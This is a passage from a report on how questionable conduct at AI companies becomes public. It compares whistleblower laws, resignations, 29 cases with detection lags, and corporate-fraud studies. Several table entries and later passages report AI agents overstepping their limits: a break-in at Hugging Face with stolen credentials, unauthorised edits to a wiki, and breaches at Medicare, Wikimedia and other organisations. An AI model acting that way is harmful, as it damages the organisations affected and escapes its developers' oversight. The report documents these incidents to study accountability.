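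Unlike the two American texts, the directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. Normally they must first report to the authorities and can go public only if no appropriate action follows within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public straight away if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent or obvious, or that the authorities would not deal with the report properly or would expose them to retaliation. This is close to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter, except that the law, rather than the employee, sets the test for when other routes have failed.

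The protection is much less useful for people in California, where most of these companies employ their researchers. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but the directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, and those laws may not help someone whose American employer fires them in the United States.

### Company policies

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. It offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation against those who report in good faith, and confirms their right to go to government agencies. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its safety framework not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Such policies can cover dangers that break no law. But the company investigates alleged breaches of its own policy, and can decide that it fired somebody for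 another reason.

Policies could help most when staff talk to external evaluators, since neither American text protects staff who do. In October 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and said its own employees should share information with METR, except in some categories, such as model designs. Such a written rule would have removed much of the uncertainty over Korbak's conversations with METR. It might not have helped Balesni, because he was worried about model designs.

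| | Lawful but dangerous practice | Talk with an external evaluator | Talk with a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic | Not covered | Not covered |
| Federal bill (pending) | Covered if the company failed to respond appropriately | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU directive | Covered only if the practice defeats the purpose of EU rules | Not covered in itself | Covered under certain conditions |
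| Company policies | Often covered if staff raise it internally | Covered as far as the company permits | Generally not covered for confidential information |

The table covers people who disclose confidential information. Someone who gives a reporter only an opinion needs less protection, because confidentiality agreements don't normally forbid opinions.

### Resignations that revealed facts, and resignations that stated opinions

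Staff who resign can't be fired for what they say, but most are still bound by the confidentiality agreements they signed when they joined. Many therefore explain their worries in general terms and leave out what they saw. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in February 2026 with public warnings about risks.

The most prominent resignation of this kind was Jacob Coxon's. He left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He was making a forecast and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule or hiding harm. His warning still had a large effect. Within days, the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development, and lawmakers were under pressure to respond.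 Coxon said METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had shocked him, so his opinion drew on facts that others had already made public.

Resignations that revealed facts are harder to find in 2026. The closest is that of Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April. He wrote on X that it was more important to AI companies' leaders "to move fast than to be secure", even against America's greatest adversaries. This is a factual claim about the leaders' priorities, and he had worked for some of them. But he was writing about the industry in general, and the post as Reuters quotes it contains no date, document or decision to check. Anonymous sources gave Reuters the details about OpenAI's shared code and untested tools. Jan Leike's 2024 statement that his team had been short of computing power was more useful, because it concerned a specific promise and gave reporters something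 to investigate.

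## Which channels worked, and how fast?

Resignations and leaks are only one way the public has learned of questionable conduct at AI companies, and usually a slow one. The table below compares 29 cases. An asterisk marks an uncertain start date, and "alleged" means neither the company nor public evidence has confirmed the main claim. Some entries, such as the Kenyan workers' pay and OpenAI's silence about the 2023 intrusion, may not have been misconduct, but they show how long a matter can stay inside a company. The table omits disputes about motive, such as the one over OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, because a motive has no start date.

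| Case | Who noticed | Who published | Detection lag | Admission lag | Correction lag | Did the correction last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: sources on Musk and Trump* | Users | Users | Probably a week at most | Same day | Same day | Doubtful, Grok avoided naming them by April |
| xAI: "white genocide" | Users | Reporter | Under a day | 1 day | Same day | Replies stopped, but new safeguards failed in July |
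| xAI: antisemitic posts | Users | Users | Under 16 hours to 2 days | Same day, 3 days for the cause | Same day | Partly, one permission returned within a week |
| xAI: searches for Musk's views | Users | Users | Up to 2 days | 2 to 4 days | 4 days | A similar ban was in place in May 2026 |
| Meta: Llama 4 rating | Outside researchers | Reporters | 1 day | 1 day | Up to 6 days, by LMArena | No reversal known |
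| OpenAI and Epoch AI: FrontierMath* | Staff (contractor) | Staff (contractor) | Under 12 weeks | Days | Promise for future work | Unknown |
| Google: no model card | Reporters | Reporters | 9 days | Same day | 13 days | Yes |
| Google: role of governments in tests | Reporters | Reporters | 15 days | 142 days | 142 days | Unknown |
| xAI: late safety framework | Outside researchers | Reporters | 3 days | None known | 99 days | Yes |
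| xAI: no system card for Grok 4 | Outside researchers | Outside researchers | About a week | None known | About 5 weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards* (alleged breach) | Outside researchers | Reporters | At most 5 days | Same day for the facts | None known | – |
| OpenAI: Superalignment computing power* (alleged) | Staff | Reporters | At most 321 days | None known | None | – |
| Microsoft: Bing test in India* | Staff | Reporters | 17 to 29 months | Unclear, after a denial | Test already over | – |
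| Meta: Books3* | Reporter | Reporter | About 6 months | About 5 months | None known | – |
| OpenAI: YouTube transcripts* (alleged) | Staff | Reporters | 13 to 30 months | None known | None known | – |
| Meta: LibGen* | Authors' lawyers | Court filings | About 21 months | Under a month | None known | – |
| Anthropic: LibGen | Authors' lawyers | Court filings | 38 to 48 months | At most 10 months | Began before exposure | Kept the pirated copies |
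| OpenAI: exit agreements* | Staff | Reporter | 52 to 64 months | 1 day | 5 days | Yes, for most people |
| Anthropic: severance terms* | Staff | Forum user | About 2 years or more | Same discussion, in part | Began before exposure | Yes, by its own account |
| OpenAI: Kenyan contractors | Staff (of the contractor) | Reporter | About 14 months | Same day for the work | Work already over | – |
| OpenAI: 2023 intrusion* | Staff | Reporters | 14 to 18 months | 28 months | None known | – |
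| Meta: chatbot rules* | Unknown | Reporter | Unknown | Same day | Up to 2 weeks before exposure | Nobody outside can check |
| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge account | Staff | Reporters | About 8 months | Same day | Unclear | – |
| OpenAI agents: Hugging Face | Affected organisation | Affected organisation | 5 days | 5 days | 3 days | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents: German wiki* | Outside researchers | Reporters | 96 to 126 days | Same day, in part | Already over | – |
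| OpenAI agents: Medicare | The developer | Affected government | 97 days | Same day | Already over | – |
| OpenAI agents: Wikimedia* (alleged) | Affected organisation | Affected organisation | At least 127 days | None known | Already over | – |
| Anthropic agents: three organisations* | The developer | The developer | 91 to 120 days | Same day | Already over | – |
| Google agents: three companies* | Unknown | Reporters | 3 to 5 months | Unclear | Already over | – |

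Reporters were the first to publish 17 of the cases but noticed only three themselves. Grouping the cases by who noticed them gives these ranges:

| Who noticed | Cases | Detection lag | Main claim unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4 | Under a day to about a week | 0 |
| Outside researchers | 5 | 1 to 126 days | 1 |
| Reporters | 3 | 9 days to about 6 months | 0 |
| Affected organisations | 2 | 5 days to at least 127 days | 1 |
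| The developer | 2 | 91 to 120 days | 0 |
| Staff | 9 | Under 12 weeks to 64 months | 2 |
| Lawyers in court cases | 2 | 21 to 48 months | 0 |
| Unknown | 2 | 3 to 5 months, where known | 0 |

Each group has too few cases for an average to mean much. The four user cases also all concern one chatbot, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

### Is it the channel or the visibility?

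Ten of the cases concern chatbot behaviour, a public model or a published document that anyone could check. Outsiders exposed all ten within about 15 days. Twelve concern decisions, contracts or data inside a company, and where the lag is known, it ranges from under 12 weeks to more than five years. This mostly fits the expected pattern, in which public conduct comes out in hours or days and internal conduct in months or years.

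Users might be fast because there are millions of them, or because they only see conduct that is easy to spot. Comparing user cases with staff cases doesn't show which explanation is right, because every user case involved visible conduct and every staff case involved hidden conduct. Three other channels handled both kinds, and each was faster when the conduct was easier to spot. Outside researchers took at most about a week to notice missing documents or a mismatched model, but more than three months to find agents on an obscure German wiki. Reporters noticed Google's missing model card in nine days, but took six months to work out what was in Books3. Hugging Face's alarms detected the theft of credentials within days, while Wikimedia took at least four months to trace requests that blended into its ordinary traffic.

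Within each of these channels, the lag was longer when the evidence was harder to recognise. This suggests that visibility explains most of the difference, although each comparison includes only one slow case. "Public" is also too broad a category, because the wiki edits and the Books3 file were both open to anyone, but people had to know where or how to look.

Litigation itself still adds some delay. Meta's use of LibGen stayed hidden for about 21 months, and the authors' lawsuit was already under way for 18 of them. Delays in disclosures by staff have a different cause. Hundreds of people understood OpenAI's exit terms as soon as they read them, but the terms stayed out of public view for 52 to 64 months because people kept quiet.

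The dates also distort the comparison, because all the visible cases date from 2025 or later, and better-hidden conduct from those years may not have surfaced yet. The gap is smaller but still present when the comparison includes only conduct that began in 2025 or later. The visible cases took up to 15 days to become public, the Tumbler Ridge account took about eight months, and the agents' conduct took from five days to about five months.

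### How strong was the proof?

Outside researchers' evidence was easiest to check when it came from published material. Anyone could run the downloadable version of Llama 4 or see whether a company had published a framework. Users' screenshots of Grok's instructions were weaker evidence until xAI confirmed the changes.

Companies were much more likely to confirm reports of internal conduct promptly when reporters had documents. Reporters had them for the exit agreements, the Kenyan contracts and Meta's chatbot rules, and each time the company confirmed the main facts within a day. They relied on what people told them for five other stories: the Superalignment team's computing power, the Bing test, the YouTube transcripts, the 2023 intrusion and the Tumbler Ridge account. Of these, only the Tumbler Ridge story brought a prompt confirmation. A company finds it much easier to ignore an anonymous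 source than its own memo, but documents aren't always necessary. Epoch AI and Anthropic both confirmed much of what people had alleged on LessWrong without them.

Court filings contain equally good documents, which the company has to hand over, but the opposing lawyers choose which lines to quote. Developers' own disclosures are hard to check because the developer holds the logs.

The table undercounts unconfirmed claims, because a claim that led nowhere was unlikely to become a case in it. This makes every channel look more reliable than it was. Unresolved claims include the anonymous one that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions, Strike 3's allegation about adult films and the complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. Staff have raised more such claims than anyone else, especially if allegations of retaliation are included. This doesn't make staff unreliable, because they tend to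 make claims about motives and internal decisions, which only the company's records could settle, while a user who complains about a chatbot's answer can post the answer.

### Did the companies change their conduct or only their wording?

The fastest corrections required little of the companies. xAI deleted lines from a prompt, and OpenAI gave up a threat that it said it had never carried out. Google and xAI eventually published the missing documents, which was a real correction because they had promised to publish them.

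In other cases, companies changed their wording, or promised to, but it is uncertain whether their conduct changed. OpenAI responded to the charge over GPT-5.3-Codex by promising to clarify the disputed clause. Meta removed passages from its chatbot rules, but nobody outside the company can see the new rules. xAI told Grok not to rely on Musk's opinions, but it is unclear whether the company ever fixed the underlying model.

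Lawsuits led to the largest payment, Anthropic's $1.5 billion, but to no known change in how either company obtained books after the exposure. No case in the table shows a company quickly giving up something expensive because of an exposure, so the speed of a correction may reflect how easy it was to make rather than which channel exposed the problem.

### A ranking

Outside researchers are the most useful channel for exposing conduct that leaves public traces. Users are faster, but they notice what is strange or offensive and would probably miss a broken promise in a policy document. Researchers can also show their work to anyone who doubts it.

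For exposing hidden conduct, staff who give documents to a reporter rank first. Their evidence gets quick admissions, and in the case of the exit agreements it ended the practice for most people within a week. Court filings rank second. They provide equally good proof, but they take years and require someone with grounds to sue. Affected organisations rank third because they can only report what reaches their own systems. Staff without documents rank fourth, although they may be the only people who know about the conduct. Disclosure by the developer ranks last for reliability, but without it the public might never have heard of the Medicare breach.

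### What research on corporate fraud found

Dyck and colleagues studied fraud at large US companies, separating who noticed a fraud from who published it. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. Law firms file such suits after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so the economists expected to miss few important frauds but to pick up many weak claims. They kept US companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed dismissed cases, settlements under $3 million and several other groups, which left 216 alleged frauds.

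Management or the board revealed 64 of these. No group dominated among the other 152. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5 percent, financial analysts 14 percent, and the media and industry regulators 13 percent each. Auditors exposed 10.5 percent, and the SEC only 7 percent. The short sellers' share is partly an inference, because the economists credited them whenever bets against a company had risen unusually before the news. When the economists weighted cases by the size of fines and settlements, the media's share rose to almost a quarter, perhaps because a journalist gains more from exposing a large fraud.

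Financial rewards mattered too. US law gives people who report fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers, which makes rewards more likely in health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said they had been fired, pushed out or given much less responsibility.

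The study covers only frauds that came out. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many did not. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after 2001. About a fifth of large listed companies had been its clients, and new auditors, reporters and investors suddenly examined them all. Suppose that a share $f$ of companies had been committing fraud, whoever their auditor was. If the chance of detection is $d$ in normal times and $s$ under this extra scrutiny, the share exposed is $fd$ among other companies and $fs$ among Andersen's former clients. Dividing one by the other gives

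$$\frac{fd}{fs}=\frac{d}{s}\ge d$$

because $s$ can't be more than 1. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on the normal chance of detection. With invented figures, if 1 percent of ordinary companies and 3 percent of former Andersen clients were exposed, at most a third of frauds would normally come out.

The economists' best estimate was also a third, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. Their four separate measures of misconduct gave estimates from 29 to 52 percent. The economists assume that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and they cite earlier research that found no difference. If the clients were more dishonest, the ratio would be too low and would exaggerate the amount of hidden fraud.

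The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, studies a different offence: fraud by people against the organisation they work for. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the discovery of 43 percent of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases.

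The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third ended within six months, and 5 percent lasted more than five years. Duration depended on both the method and the culprit:

| Type of case | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Found by surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Found through a tip | 12 months |
| Found by external audit | 18 months |
| Found after notice from the police | 24 months |
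| Committed by an ordinary employee | 8 months |
| Committed by a manager | 14 months |
| Committed by an owner or executive | 23 months |

Organisations with a hotline or other formal way to report fraud caught it after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Better-run organisations may be more likely to have hotlines, so hotlines may not explain the difference.

### Why the figures do not carry over

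The organisations in the ACFE survey were the victims of the fraud, so they usually had a reason to catch the culprit, whereas OpenAI had no such reason to expose its own exit agreements. The survey's median of 12 months is also the time until somebody detected the fraud, not until the public heard of it, and the organisation alerted the media in only 1 percent of cases. The median therefore can't serve as a benchmark for the detection lags above. The sample isn't random either, because each investigator described the largest case they had completed between January 2024 and September 2025.

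The shareholder lawsuits are a closer comparison because the company itself was accused. But short sellers and analysts watch listed companies, and OpenAI has been private throughout these cases. Auditors know how to check financial accounts, but few AI cases involve false accounts, and there is no established way to audit a chatbot's instructions or a safety team's share of computing power. The 29 AI cases are also a selection of known cases, not a representative sample, so although staff noticed 9 of them, we can't conclude that staff notice a third of AI misconduct.

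The estimate that a third of frauds come to light doesn't apply to AI companies, because it depends on Andersen's collapse and on a legal definition of fraud. The Hugging Face break-in had a similar effect to that collapse. Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google came to light within about ten weeks, which strongly suggests that ordinary scrutiny had been missing a good deal. But nobody can calculate a detection rate from the break-in, because every large developer came under suspicion at once, leaving no comparison group like the companies that Andersen had never audited.

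### Data on people who speak up

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and over 80 percent had done so by their last report. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation.

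The three-year median is similar to the lags in the slower AI cases, but it measures how long wrongdoing lasted rather than how long it stayed secret. The sample is also small and leaves out people whose reports failed or who never reported anything. Beri and Baker point out that fame probably distorts the 13 percent anonymity rate, since a named person makes a better news story.

Anonymity looks much more common among AI cases. In 2026, AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect employees in AI, published 22 cases chosen from more than 70. The insiders were named in 6 and anonymous in 16. The anonymous disclosures all date from March 2025 to February 2026, and 11 of them concern OpenAI or xAI. Some of the named cases concern Facebook and Tesla rather than the leading chatbot developers. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is far outpacing named disclosure, but the ratio may reflect which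 cases it chose.

AIWI also found that every named insider had tried internal channels first and that some change at the company followed each disclosure. The second finding probably overstates how often whistleblowing leads to change, because people whose disclosures change nothing are less likely to become known. AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate the accounts. Lists like this can also credit insiders with discoveries that others made first. AIWI counts Meta's specially tuned benchmark model among the patterns in its anonymous cases, although outsiders had shown from public material that there were two versions of Llama 4.

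In February 2026, anonymous insiders said that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal Slack messages, emails and documents to identify who had access to the leaked information. If staff believe this, even those who would only speak anonymously have more to fear, which could affect how fast staff speak up in future.

There is less survey evidence on whether workers are willing to report misconduct. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which 82 percent of AI workers stayed quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. Silence in a meeting is a poor measure of whether someone would report serious misconduct, since the same person might write to a manager afterwards. *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (Outten & Golden,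 2026) found that one in three US workers would not report misconduct because they feared the consequences. More than 1,000 people responded, but the law firm that commissioned the survey represents whistleblowers, and the results don't show AI staff separately.

A survey by AIWI and Coventry University asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they could raise and what stops them. AIWI plans to publish a report that doesn't compare companies. Respondents choose whether to take part, so those with strong views may be overrepresented. They needn't name their employer, and the organisers don't check identities because they promised anonymity. The organisers instead use their recruitment methods and trivia questions to screen out impostors.

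A list of exposed cases cannot show how many concerns staff raise that never become public. Companies could show this by publishing yearly counts of reports received, investigated and upheld. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* states that none of the major AI companies publish outcome data on their internal reporting systems, and quotes an insider who found it uncomfortable even to ask how the system worked. Transformer notes that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team.
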